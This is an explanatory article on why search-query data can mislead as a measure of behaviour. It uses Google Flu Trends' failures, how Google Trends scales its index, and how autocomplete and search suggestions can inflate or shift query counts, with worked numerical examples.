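# Limits of search data as a measure of population behaviour when search engines and their users change

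## How search counts are turned into estimates of behaviour

Search data are counts of the words that people type into a search engine. Since the late 2000s, researchers and public bodies have used them to estimate things that official statistics record only after a delay, such as flu, unemployment claims and car sales. Estimating a current value before the official figure is published is called nowcasting. Researchers convert the counts into estimates with a statistical model fitted to past data, because the counts do not measure illness or unemployment directly. The estimates can go wrong when the search engine changes its pages, when different people start using it, or when the company that publishes the counts compiles them differently.

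Tracking flu was one of the first uses of search counts. Each week, about 4,000 outpatient providers tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, how many patients they saw and how many of them had influenza-like illness (ILI). CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines ILI as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. The percentage of visits that are for ILI is the reference series, the official figures that a search-based model is built to reproduce.

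These reports take time to gather. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending November 21 came out on November 30, nine days later, and its figures were still preliminary. In September, CDC had needed six days. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) puts the delay for weekly flu hospital admissions at one week. Search data are available almost immediately, and *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that could estimate a week's ILI percentage about a day after the searches took place.

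The economists Varian and Choi (2009) suggested in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* that searches made in the first weeks of March about buying vehicles could help estimate that month's car sales before the official figure appears in mid-April.

### From counts to an index

A raw count of searches for a term depends on both interest in the term and the search engine's overall traffic. If twice as many people use Google, roughly twice as many will search for "flu", even if flu is no more common. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* explains how Google Trends, the public website where Google publishes search data, accounts for this. Google first divides the searches for a term by all searches at the same time and place. It then rescales the results so that the highest value in the chosen period is 100.

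Search share = searches for the term ÷ all searches in the same place and period

Search index = 100 × search share ÷ highest search share in the chosen period

The table shows both steps with invented counts. The last two columns show the index someone would download after week 4 and again after week 5.

| Week | Searches for the term | All searches | Search share | Index, downloaded after week 4 | Index, downloaded after week 5 |
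|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.020% | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,000,000 | 0.030% | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 480 | 1,200,000 | 0.040% | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 480 | 1,600,000 | 0.030% | 75 | 60 |
| 5 | 800 | 1,600,000 | 0.050% | – | 100 |

Between weeks 3 and 4, the index drops by a quarter because the total number of searches grew while the same number of people searched for the term. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends* warns that a falling line means a term is becoming less popular relative to other searches, which can happen even when the number of searches for it holds steady.

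Week 5 is a new peak, so every earlier value shrinks. *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, by Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist, gives a smaller example. The values 1000 and 2000 become 50 and 100; when 3000 follows, the three become 33, 67 and 100. Rescaling changes the levels but preserves the ratios between weeks, apart from rounding. Someone who fits a model to the first download in the table and then takes week 4 from the second will enter 60 instead of 75, an error of a fifth caused entirely by the rescaling.

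Google (2025) announced a programming interface that uses the same scale for every request, so users can add new weeks without downloading the old ones again. It still does not provide absolute search counts, and Google has so far opened it only to selected testers.

According to Google, the index divides a term's share of searches by the highest share in the period. Djorno and colleagues instead write that Google in effect returns 100 × (k/n) ÷ (K/N), where k/n is the term's share in the sample of searches that Google draws and K/N is its share among all searches. Those two shares differ only by sampling error, so this formula would give a value near 100 every week, in or out of flu season.

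### The regression

Ginsberg and colleagues, a team from Google and CDC, worked with search shares taken from Google's own logs and so did not need the index. They took the 50 million most common US queries and tested how well each one, by itself, tracked CDC's ILI percentages in nine regions. They then added up the shares of the 45 best into a single search share, Q, and related it to the percentage of doctor visits for ILI, P:

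logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

The logit of a proportion p is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and using it keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. β₀ is the intercept, β₁ is the slope and ε is the error term. The team estimated the coefficients from 128 weeks of data, ending in March 2007, for each of the nine regions, or 1,152 points in all. The estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with CDC's figures across regions. The mean correlation was 0.97 on 42 later weeks that the team had not used to fit the model.

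As a hypothetical example, suppose the slope is 1, and in an ordinary week 0.07% of searches are flu-related and 2% of doctor visits are for ILI. The intercept is then about 3.37. If the search share doubles to 0.14%, the estimated odds of an ILI visit also double, and the estimated ILI percentage rises from 2% to 3.9%.

Ginsberg and colleagues fitted one pair of coefficients for all nine regions, so the model gives 3.9% whenever the search share is 0.14%, whether in New England or the South, in October or February, or in years after the data end. Keeping the coefficients fixed means assuming that equally ill people will continue to search in the same way and visit doctors at the same rate, and that the search engine will continue to respond in the same way. Google launched Google Flu Trends, a public service based on this regression, in November 2008, and its estimates later ran far above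 the CDC's figures.

### What can move a search share

To see where the assumption can fail, it helps to split the search share by who is searching. Divide all users into groups. Let w be a group's share of all searches, and let r be the rate at which the group types the term, meaning the fraction of its own searches that are for the term. Then

Q = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

This is arithmetic and holds for any division into groups. Illness affects the count only through each group's search rate, which depends on how many of its members are ill or worried and on what the search page shows them while they type and read. Someone who types "flu" and then clicks on a suggested search for flu treatments adds a second flu search to the count without being any sicker.

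The figures can therefore change in three ways while illness stays the same. An interface effect changes the rates through the search engine's suggestions, ranking or answers. A composition effect changes the weights, because different people or different kinds of search make up the total. A collection effect changes the published figure but not Q, because Google locates, samples, filters or masks searches differently.

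The next table continues the invented model. Younger users make 60% of searches and include flu terms in 0.05% of them, while older users make the other 40% and include flu terms in 0.10%. Flu terms therefore appear in 0.07% of all searches in an ordinary week.

| What changes | True search share | Published search share | Model's estimate of ILI visits | Actual ILI visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
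| Nothing | 0.070% | 0.070% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| More illness: both groups' rates rise by a fifth | 0.084% | 0.084% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| A new suggestion on the page: both rates rise by a fifth | 0.084% | 0.084% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Younger users now make 75% of searches | 0.0625% | 0.0625% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Google's published figures come out a tenth higher | 0.070% | 0.077% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

In the second and third rows of figures, more illness and a new suggestion produce exactly the same search share, so someone who has only that number can't tell which of them caused it.

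A change in the groups' weights matters only if the groups search at different rates. If younger and older users had both typed flu terms in 0.07% of their searches, the fourth row would show no error. A collection error of constant size does not affect the search index, since it raises the peak as much as every other week, but it distorts the index if it starts partway through the series.

The groups can also be types of search rather than types of people. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, made up 6.8% of searches in October data from Similarweb, a traffic-measurement company. If people phrase a health question differently to a chatbot than in a search box, growth in conversational search changes the weights even when the same people are searching.

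### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship

When more people fall ill, the search share and the percentage of doctor visits both rise. The model is designed to track such changes, and its estimate is still right because the relationship between the two has not changed. In the last three rows of the table, that relationship has changed. A search share of 0.084% used to go with 2.4% of visits and now goes with 2.0%. If such a change in the relationship lasts, it is a break.

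An unusual search series is therefore not enough to establish a break. The worst flu season in twenty years would push the search share outside the range used to fit the model, which would be a change in the inputs. The estimates might still be poor if the straight line in log-odds fits badly at such extreme values, but that poor fit would have existed before the season began.

Some changes in the relationship between searches and illness are temporary. A news scare can prompt healthy people to search for a fortnight, after which the old relationship returns. When a team from Google and the CDC evaluated Google Flu Trends during the 2009 H1N1 ("swine flu") pandemic, they left two weeks in late April and early May out of their accuracy figures because media attention had been so intense. Their paper, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues,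 2011), calls those weeks the "erratic period".

The relationship between searches and official figures can also change because the official definition changes, even if search behaviour stays the same. Until the 2021–22 season, CDC's definition of influenza-like illness (ILI) covered only patients "without a known cause other than influenza". CDC then dropped that condition, so a patient with a fever and a cough from another known infection now counts. The same amount of illness in the population can therefore produce a higher ILI percentage than before, and a model fitted to the older figures would underestimate it.

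### What the count measures

These estimates depend on construct validity, which is whether a count measures what its users take it to measure. A search share measures what people type into a search engine, and the ILI percentage measures doctor visits by people with certain symptoms, whatever virus they have. Neither is a count of flu infections, and the two agree only as long as infection leads to searches and to doctor visits in steady proportions.

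A query can closely track past flu data without having anything to do with flu. The 100 queries that best tracked influenza-like illness in the data of Ginsberg and colleagues included searches about high school basketball, whose season, like flu's, falls in winter, and "Oscar nominations", which ranked 81st. Of the 55 queries ranked just below the 45 the team chose, 19 were unrelated to flu. The chosen queries all concerned illness, but people may type them for reasons other than being ill. The team noted that a panic among healthy people or the recall of a popular cold remedy could make their estimates wrong. Google likewise acknowledges that a spike in Trends means many users are searching for a topic "for some unspecified reason".

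A relationship that held under one set of conditions may not hold under another, and the usual check, which tests a model on held-back data, does little to test for this. Ginsberg and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.97 on 42 held-back weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, but those weeks contained another ordinary winter flu season, so the result showed that the model worked under familiar conditions. The 2009 pandemic, which began in spring with a new virus, was a harder test. Cook and colleagues found that the correlation between the original model's estimates and CDC's figures was 0.906 before the pandemic and 0.290 during its first wave, from March to August 2009.

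In the second wave the correlation recovered to 0.916, but the typical error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic. The estimates rose and fell at the right times but were much too low. The queries were part of the reason. Terms for complications of flu, and for the symptoms of those complications, made up 48% of the original model's search volume. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track doctor visits through the pandemic, while searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below the level implied by the old relationship.

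Cook and colleagues could not say for certain why the search-based estimates did not match CDC's figures in the first wave of the pandemic. People may use different words for flu in summer than in winter. There is also some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised CDC's figure for a given amount of illness. If so, some of the mismatch came from changes in doctor visits rather than in searches.

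## Google Flu Trends and the dispute over why it failed

Google Flu Trends published estimates of flu activity from November 2008 until August 2015, and Google revised the model three times. The US estimates were much too low in spring 2009 and much too high in the winter of 2012–13. Google blamed the high estimates on news coverage of flu. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) traced at least part of the error to changes in Google's own search engine, a case the same team had first made in *Science* that March. Many of the original matches between searches and flu may also have been accidental. *Epidemiological methods in transition*, a review from January 2025, lists spurious correlations and overfitting alongside news coverage as explanations.

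### Fifty million search terms and four winters

Ginsberg and colleagues had many search terms but little flu data. They fitted 450 million models, one for each query in each region, but their 1,152 data points came from only four winters. The nine regions often have their flu seasons at about the same time, so they added less information than nine independent histories would have. The CDC reported no figures outside the flu season, so the data included no summers.

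With so many candidate queries, some will match the flu figures by luck. If only one unrelated query in a million happened to follow the figures closely, a pool of 50 million would still contain 50 such queries, more than the 45 in the final model. A model built on such matches is overfitted, meaning that it fits coincidences in the old data and does worse on new data.

As a precaution, the team fitted each model to three-quarters of the weeks, tested it on the remaining quarter, and favored queries that followed flu in all nine regions. They also left obviously unrelated queries in the pool, reasoning that if these ranked highest, the method was not working. In *Science*, Lazer and colleagues wrote that the developers had weeded out seasonal terms such as high school basketball, and took this as a warning of overfitting. Ginsberg and colleagues instead describe an automatic cutoff after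 the top 45 queries, the number that gave the highest accuracy on the held-out weeks. Basketball ranked below the cutoff.

### The missed wave of 2009

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured how much of the first swine flu wave Google Flu Trends missed. They compared Google's estimates with official figures for the United States, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City over ten flu seasons, from June 2003 to March 2013. The city figures came from emergency department visits, which the health department collects with a delay of about one day, so Google's estimates were no faster there. For each series, they estimated the expected percentage of visits in a week without an epidemic, then added up the weekly excess above that baseline.

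In spring 2009, CDC's national figures rose above the baseline by a total of 10.3 percentage points, while Google's estimates rose by 0.3. In New York City, the totals were 55.5 and 1.3. Flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency visits there in the worst week, but Google's estimates for New York never went above 1.4%.

Olson and colleagues nevertheless found a close correlation for this wave, with a national R² of 0.91, whereas Cook and colleagues had reported a correlation of only 0.290. Olson and colleagues' data started about a month later and included the two weeks of heavy news coverage that Cook and colleagues had left out. Correlation is a poor measure here because it doesn't reflect the size of the changes. In New York City the R² was 0.78, but when emergency visits for flu-like illness rose by one percentage point, Google's estimate rose by only about 0.05.

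Google launched a revised model on September 24, 2009, after adding data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 queries. Symptom searches made up 69% of the search volume, up from 8% in the original model, and 72% of the queries contained the word "flu", up from 14%. The new model reproduced the spring wave well nationally, as expected, since Google had fitted it to those weeks. For New York City, it still recovered only 15.4 of the 55.5 points. Its first live test was the autumn wave, when the national estimate peaked at 7.1% and CDC's figure at 7.7%.

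### Two years of high estimates

The next failure was an overestimate. From August 21, 2011, to September 1, 2013, Google's national estimate was higher than the CDC's figure in 100 of 108 weeks.

The first winter of this run attracted little notice. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own account of the problem, gives an average error of 0.30 percentage points from the launch until the 2012–13 season. In the worst week, which began on January 1, 2012, Google estimated 2.86% and CDC reported 1.74%. The gap was only about one percentage point, but it made the estimate almost two-thirds too high.

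For the week starting January 13, 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%. *When Google got flu wrong*, a news article in *Nature*, made the discrepancy widely known that February. By Olson and colleagues' measure, Google estimated the season's intensity at 2.7 times its actual level nationally and three times in New York City. The national estimates also crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks early and peaked three weeks late.

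In their *Science* article, Lazer and colleagues compared Google's flu estimates with forecasts made from past CDC reports alone. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.486 percentage points, while a forecast from already published CDC figures, adjusted for the time of year, was off by 0.311. Even CDC data three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google did.

The search data were still useful alongside official figures. When the team combined Google's estimates with the older CDC figures and with Google's own recent errors, the average error fell to 0.232, a quarter less than with CDC data alone. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also reports that adding Google's estimates to past official figures cut errors by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model used.

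### Google's repairs and the end of the service

In October 2013 Google announced that it would reduce the influence of searches that surged with news coverage and replace its regression with a method called Elastic Net. The old model added up all the searches on its list, so a term's influence depended on how many people typed it. Elastic Net and a related method, the LASSO, give each term its own weight and shrink the weights of unhelpful terms toward zero.

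Copeland and colleagues show what several models would have estimated in the bad winter. The values are percentages of doctor visits.

| Week starting | CDC | Google's published estimate | Old model refitted to 2003–2012 | LASSO | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 6.74 | 5.26 |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 6.03 | 5.15 |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 6.20 |
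| January 13, 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 6.88 | 5.82 |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 6.35 | 5.39 |

In the week of January 13, refitting the old model to newer data would have removed about two-fifths of the error, and Elastic Net would have removed more than three-quarters. None of the models matches the timing of the CDC's figure, which drops after the week of December 23, while all the estimates are higher in January than before Christmas.

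Google applied the update to estimates from August 1, 2013, according to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*. Lazer and colleagues checked the results the following March. The estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% above CDC's. The average error had fallen to 0.211 percentage points, slightly better than the 0.233 of a forecast from CDC data and the time of year, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding CDC data and past errors to Google's estimates reduced the average error to 0.085 points. In the six weeks for which the team had both versions, the new estimates were 12.4% lower than the old ones. The team could not tell whether Google had captured the relationship between searches and flu more accurately or had just lowered all its estimates.

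They also had trouble working out which model had produced which numbers. A file that Google had labeled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years actually contained the 2008 model's. The team discovered this only by finding an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. For one week in October 2013, Google's main page showed 1.405% and its historical file showed 0.328%, supposedly from the same model. The team found no one at Google who would explain the difference.

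Google revised the model once more in August 2014 and stopped publishing estimates a year later. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) found that the last version was not markedly better than earlier ones, and noted that Google never gave a reason for closing the service.

### What outside researchers could do with the same searches

Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*, built their own model from public data. They used Google Correlate, a Google tool that listed the searches most closely correlated with any series a user supplied. From it they took the 100 queries that best followed CDC's figures between September 2003 and March 2009. They then gave each query its own weight with the LASSO, and recalculated the weights every week using CDC data up to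 two weeks old:

logit(I(t)) = a₁(t) × logit(Q₁(t)) + … + a₁₀₀(t) × logit(Q₁₀₀(t)) + ε

I(t) is the proportion of doctor visits in week t that are for flu-like illness, Qᵢ(t) is query i's share of searches that week, and aᵢ(t) is that query's weight that week.

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of both sets of estimates in percentage points.

| Period | Google's estimates | Santillana and colleagues' model |
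|---|---|---|
| March–August 2009 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| August–December 2009 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| December 2009–September 2012 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| September 2012–May 2013 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The new model's errors were less than half the size of Google's in the last period, although Google's estimates had a slightly higher correlation with CDC's figures (0.927 against 0.919). The comparison is not entirely equal, because the new model was updated with new CDC reports every week and Google's was not. It does show that a model built on searches could have done far better in both bad periods.

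Kandula and Shaman think critics judged Google Flu Trends by an unfair standard. CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports arrive, and most earlier studies compared Google's estimates with the final version. Officials at the time had only the first version, which also contained errors. Kandula and Shaman measured how much Google's estimates and CDC's first releases each differed from the final figures over six seasons, for the country and its ten health regions.

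Excluding 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was 0.364, about 2.5 times the 0.143 for the CDC's first releases, though Google's figure was available roughly a week earlier. In 2012–13, Google's error was 5.847, about 33 times the CDC's 0.175.

They then used CDC's and Google's figures from the preceding three weeks to correct Google's estimates with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. This cut the mean squared error by 44% in ordinary seasons, from 0.382 to 0.215, and by 89% in 2012–13, from 5.753 to 0.617.

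Kandula and Shaman conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's first releases. Their figures don't seem to support this, because the error of the corrected estimates, 0.215, is higher than that of the first releases, 0.143. They compare 0.215 with 0.301, which appears to be the error of a forecast made one week ahead from CDC's releases, since its values for each season average to the forecast error they report elsewhere in the paper. Beating that forecast is still useful, because it means that searches added information during the days when CDC had not yet published anything.

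### The winter explanation

None of these corrections required knowing why the estimates had gone wrong. Matching the errors to events at the time makes the explanations easier to compare.

| Period | Google's national estimate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Missed nearly all of the wave | New virus, out of season, intense news coverage |
| Autumn 2009 | Peak of 7.1%, against CDC's 7.7% | Same virus, revised model |
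| First week of 2012 | About 65% too high | Mild season, half a year after Google added suggested searches |
| Mid-January 2013 | More than double CDC's figure | Moderately severe season, intense news coverage |
| Winter 2013–14 | Peak about 30% too high | Google now damping searches that surged with the news |

In *Science*, Lazer and colleagues called the first model "part flu detector, part winter detector". That description fits the model's performance in spring 2009, when it barely detected a flu wave that came as winter searches were falling.

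Search terms that follow the winter season can easily be mistaken for signs of flu. In the Google Correlate list that Santillana and colleagues used, the 100 queries that best tracked flu included "harlem globetrotters", "virginia wrestling" and "spring break dates". As far as outsiders can tell, Google chose better terms for Flu Trends. But the original model relied heavily on searches about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, which people look up every winter for reasons other than flu, so even medically sensible terms could match flu partly because of the season.

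The model was also less accurate after the period used to fit it. Olson and colleagues found that its national R² fell from 0.91 in that period to 0.64 afterward, and its R² in the Mid-Atlantic states fell from 0.79 to 0.27. Overfitting could explain the drop, but the later period also included a pandemic, which could have made even a sound model less accurate.

Overfitting to winter explains the high estimates after 2011 much less well. Flu came in winter in both seasons, and the revised model's data included a summer outbreak. Also, if search terms had matched flu levels only by chance and then stopped matching, the errors should have gone in both directions, but the estimates were too high in more than nine weeks out of ten.

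### The news explanation

Google attributed the failure to alarming news, which it said had led healthy people to search for flu. Copeland and colleagues had known about this danger since the launch in 2008, when *The New York Times* printed one of the model's queries and searches for it immediately rose. They cite this as the reason for keeping the list of queries secret. Google had also built detectors that removed sudden spikes from the data. Most news-driven spikes lasted three to seven days, but the detectors could not correct for interest that stayed high for a whole season.

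The timing in January 2013 supports them. CDC's figure for doctor visits was highest in the week of December 23 and then fell, while Google's search-based estimate kept climbing for three more weeks. Google's estimate peaked in the week that began the day after New York State declared a public health emergency over flu, which is covered in the press reports Olson and colleagues cite.

Santillana and colleagues chose their search terms independently of Google and updated the weights every week, but their estimate for that season was also too high, peaking at 7.7% against CDC's 6.1%. This suggests that flu searches in general had surged and that the problem wasn't limited to Google's list of terms. Two weeks later, the weekly updates corrected the model by giving less weight to searches about flu's incubation period and more to searches for flu symptoms. Terms that suggest worry, such as "is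 flu contagious", also lost weight over the years.

Lazer and colleagues raise two objections. The first concerns the chart Google offered as evidence, which compares errors with the amount of flu news. The chart is labelled 2004 to 2013, but the news line seems to begin only in 2010, so it leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu panic of 2009. The 2009 model's estimates stayed accurate during both.

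That is less damaging than it sounds, because Google fitted the 2009 model to data that included the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu. This would have favored search terms that stayed steady through both. The only live test was in autumn 2009, when the estimates did well, but we don't know how news coverage that autumn compared with coverage in January 2013.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the estimate for the first week of 2012 was already about 65% too high, a year before the coverage that Google blamed. Because flu was so mild that winter, the error in percentage points was less than a fifth of the error a year later, so it looks negligible on a chart of absolute errors like Google's.

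The earlier error and news coverage could both have contributed to Google's overestimate. News coverage in 2013 cannot explain an error that existed in 2012. But if that 65% error had carried over to the week of January 13, 2013, it would have raised CDC's 4.52% only to about 7.4%. Google estimated 10.56%, so roughly half of the excess would still need another cause, and news coverage is a good candidate. This calculation is rough because the earlier error may not have stayed the same size.

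### The search-engine explanation

Lazer and colleagues think the earlier error came from what they call algorithm dynamics, the changes engineers make to a service and changes in how consumers use it. Their *Science* article cites two changes at Google. In June 2011 Google reported that its results pages now suggested additional searches, and a general search about flu could bring up suggested searches for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which might lead people to look up how to tell flu from a cold. Either change could have inflated the counts.

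The team used Google Correlate to look for signs of this. They retrieved the searches that correlated best with Google's flu estimates, did the same for the CDC's figures, and compared the two lists. Searches for flu treatments and for the difference between a cold and the flu correlated closely with the errors in Google's estimates.

The June 2011 change came about two months before the run of high estimates began. A permanent change to the page would also explain why the estimates stayed high for two years, both during and between flu seasons. The February 2012 change came too late to explain the error that January, though it could have contributed to later errors.

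The match in dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google changes its search engine all the time. Its search blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone, so some change would have come shortly before the errors whenever they started. The estimates were also inaccurate before June 2011. Kandula and Shaman calculated that their mean squared error across the country and its regions was 0.545 in the 2010–11 season and 0.353 in 2011–12. Squared errors tend to be smaller in a mild season, so the lower figure doesn't show that the estimates improved, but it does make a sharp change in summer 2011 harder to see.

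The evidence from Google Correlate is also indirect. Google never published the 45 original terms or the roughly 160 that replaced them, so nobody outside the company can check how many of the suspect searches were in the model. Google Correlate didn't return any of the few sample terms that Google had released. It also offered only national data, while Google had chosen the model's terms region by region. A frightened but healthy person might also search for flu treatments or ask whether a cold is flu, so news coverage could have produced the same pattern.

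Google's disclosures about the 2009 model give some reason to doubt the explanation based on treatment searches. In Cook and colleagues' breakdown, cold and flu remedies made up 4% of the model's search volume and antibiotics none. The listed categories leave about 7% unaccounted for. Even if that 7% was all treatment searches, the total would be about 11%, and treatment searches would have had to grow more than fivefold to raise the overall volume by half. Search suggestions might instead have increased the symptom searches that dominated the model, but Lazer and colleagues singled out treatment searches.

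The weights in Santillana and colleagues' model also suggest that search suggestions did not inflate treatment searches. If they had, a model updated every week to correct its errors should have given those searches less weight over time. Instead, terms related to treatment and complications, such as "expectorant", gained weight. However, an expectorant is a cough medicine, and someone who clicks on a suggestion about treating flu may never type the word. The weights of individual terms are also hard to interpret when many of the terms rise and fall together.

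## How suggestions, ranking and answer pages change what people type

Lazer and colleagues' explanation for the high flu estimates depends on the search interface changing what people type. Interfaces do this in three main ways. Autocomplete and related searches steer people toward particular wordings. Better ranking, or an answer at the top of the page, saves people a second search. Conversational search encourages people to write longer questions and ask follow-ups.

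Researchers know a good deal about how suggestions, ranking and answer pages affect clicks on websites, but much less about how they affect the searches themselves, which are the data a flu model uses.

### How often Google changes its search engine

Google's search blog listed 86 changes for June and July 2012, or about 1.4 a day. Return On Now's *Google Algorithm Testing* (2014), an article on search engine optimization, gives 665 for all of 2012, or 1.8 a day. Google reported around 3,600 for 2019. Its latest official count, in *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, is 4,781 launches in 2023, or 13 a day. Google may not have counted changes the same way throughout, so the true increase could be smaller.

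At that rate, there are about 90 launches a week. Most probably have no effect on flu searches, but with so many, a match in dates is even weaker evidence than it was for the June 2011 change.

Google also ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic in 2023. In these experiments, it turned on a feature for a small percentage of people, usually starting at 0.1%, and compared their behaviour, including how many queries they made, with that of a group without it. Google therefore has direct measurements of many interface effects, though its account of the testing gives no results for individual features.

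### Steering people toward a wording

Suppose people make 10,000 searches for "flu" and 1,000 for "flu treatment" in an ordinary week. The search engine then starts suggesting "flu treatment" after every search for "flu", and people take the suggestion 20% of the time. That adds 2,000 searches for "flu treatment", so the count triples to 3,000 even though no more people are ill.

The effect on the count for "flu" depends on when the suggestion appears. Related searches appear on the results page, after people have already searched for "flu", so the count stays at 10,000. Autocomplete suggestions appear while people are still typing, so 2,000 of them never search for "flu" alone and the count falls to 8,000.

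The table shows the resulting estimate for both versions, calculated using the regression from the first section with a slope of 1. The true level stays at 2.0% of doctor visits, and each model's estimate was correct before the suggestion appeared.

| Terms in the model | Count with a related search | Estimate | Count with autocomplete | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flu treatment" only | 1,000 → 3,000 | 5.8% | 1,000 → 3,000 | 5.8% |
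| "flu" only | 10,000 → 10,000 | 2.0% | 10,000 → 8,000 | 1.6% |
| Both, added together | 11,000 → 13,000 | 2.4% | 11,000 → 11,000 | 2.0% |

Google's original model added up the searches for all its terms, so autocomplete could move people from one listed term to another without affecting the estimate. In models that give each term its own weight, like the one Santillana and colleagues built, the same shift can change the estimate. If such a model gave the logit of "flu" a weight of 0.7 and the logit of "flu treatment" a weight of 0.3, its estimate in the autocomplete example would rise to 2.4%, even though the total number of flu searches had not changed.

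The size of the distortion depends on how common the two terms are. If A people search for the common term, B people already search for the suggested one, and a fraction s of the first group takes the suggestion, then

growth in the suggested term = 1 + s × A/B

In this example, the suggestion multiplies the count for "flu treatment" by 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 3. If the term had started with 10,000 searches, the same suggestion would have raised its count by only a fifth. Rare terms that are close in meaning to very common ones are therefore the riskiest to build a model on.

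### How many people take suggestions

A 20% uptake is probably high for an average suggestion. *A Novel Combined Term Suggestion Service for Domain-Specific Digital Libraries* (2011) compares four services that suggested search terms to users of a digital library. People used the most popular service in 14% of searches and the least popular in 3%.

In a field experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded what people clicked on Google's results pages on their own computers. Clicks that stayed within Google averaged 0.10 to 0.13 per search. These included clicks on the image tab, the news tab and suggested searches, so suggested searches got at most about one click for every eight searches. A prominent suggestion for one particular query could still get a much higher click rate than that average.

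A suggestion can distort an estimate even when few people take it. If only 3% of people searching for "flu" took the suggestion "flu treatment", the count for that term would rise from 1,000 to 1,300, and a model that used only that term would give an estimate of 2.6% instead of 2.0%.

Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014) analyzed 1.6 million Bing queries in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*. People used lower-ranked autocomplete suggestions less often. When they did use a suggestion, 38% of the time it was just after typing the last letter of a word. Use also varied with the type of query, so a change to autocomplete would probably affect some topics more than others. Mitra and colleagues think people favor the top suggestions because of their position. If so, reordering the list would change which wordings people choose. But the top suggestions are also usually the best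 guesses, and the log data aren't enough to fully separate the effect of position from the effect of quality.

People can also accept a suggestion without changing what they search for. If someone was going to type "flu symptoms" anyway and picks it from the list after three letters, the suggestion saves some typing but doesn't change the search count.

A better test is to remove a suggestion and see how the count changes. In 2016 Google stopped suggesting the question "are Jews evil". *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) cites a calculation by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz that people asked such questions about 10% less in the following 12 months than in the 12 months before. The Media Diversity Institute dates the removal to December 2016, when newspapers were also writing about Google's suggestions. That coverage could also have affected the count, and there was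 no comparison group.

If the removal caused the whole fall, the suggestion had been producing about a tenth of the searches. Losing a tenth of its searches would lower a flu model's estimate from 2.0% to 1.8%. That change is much smaller than the hypothetical tripling, though suggestions may influence people more when they are unsure how to word a health question.

### The feedback loop

Autocomplete takes its suggestions from earlier searches. Google starts with common and trending queries that match what the person has typed. *Efficient and Effective Query Auto-Completion* (2020), which describes eBay's system, explains that such systems usually score each candidate by how often people have searched for it. Autocomplete therefore suggests popular queries, more people choose them, and each choice is logged as another search that later suggestions draw on.

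Hiemstra calls this a destructive feedback loop, because the system may never detect that a suggestion was bad. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of research on product and media recommenders, reports the same pattern in simulations, where popular items became more popular and unpopular items became less popular. People can also start the loop on purpose. Hiemstra cites researchers who found hundreds of thousands of manipulated suggestions on major search engines.

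An invented example shows how the loop can affect search data. Each week 1,000 people search for either "flu symptoms" or "signs of flu". The search engine suggests whichever wording was more common the week before. One person in five takes the suggestion, and the rest type the wording they prefer.

Suppose 1,000 people search, and 55% of them prefer the phrase "flu symptoms". Without suggestions, it would get 550 searches. If the search engine suggests it and 200 people accept the suggestion regardless of preference, it gets 640, because 440 of the other 800 type it themselves. If tastes then change and only 45% prefer it, it still gets 560 searches, so it stays ahead and the search engine keeps suggesting it.

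"Flu symptoms" loses its place only when fewer than 37.5% of people prefer it. Its count then drops from about 500 one week to about 300 the next, although hardly anyone has changed their preference that week. A researcher who tracked only "flu symptoms" would see an apparent 40% fall in interest, even though the combined count for the two wordings had not changed.

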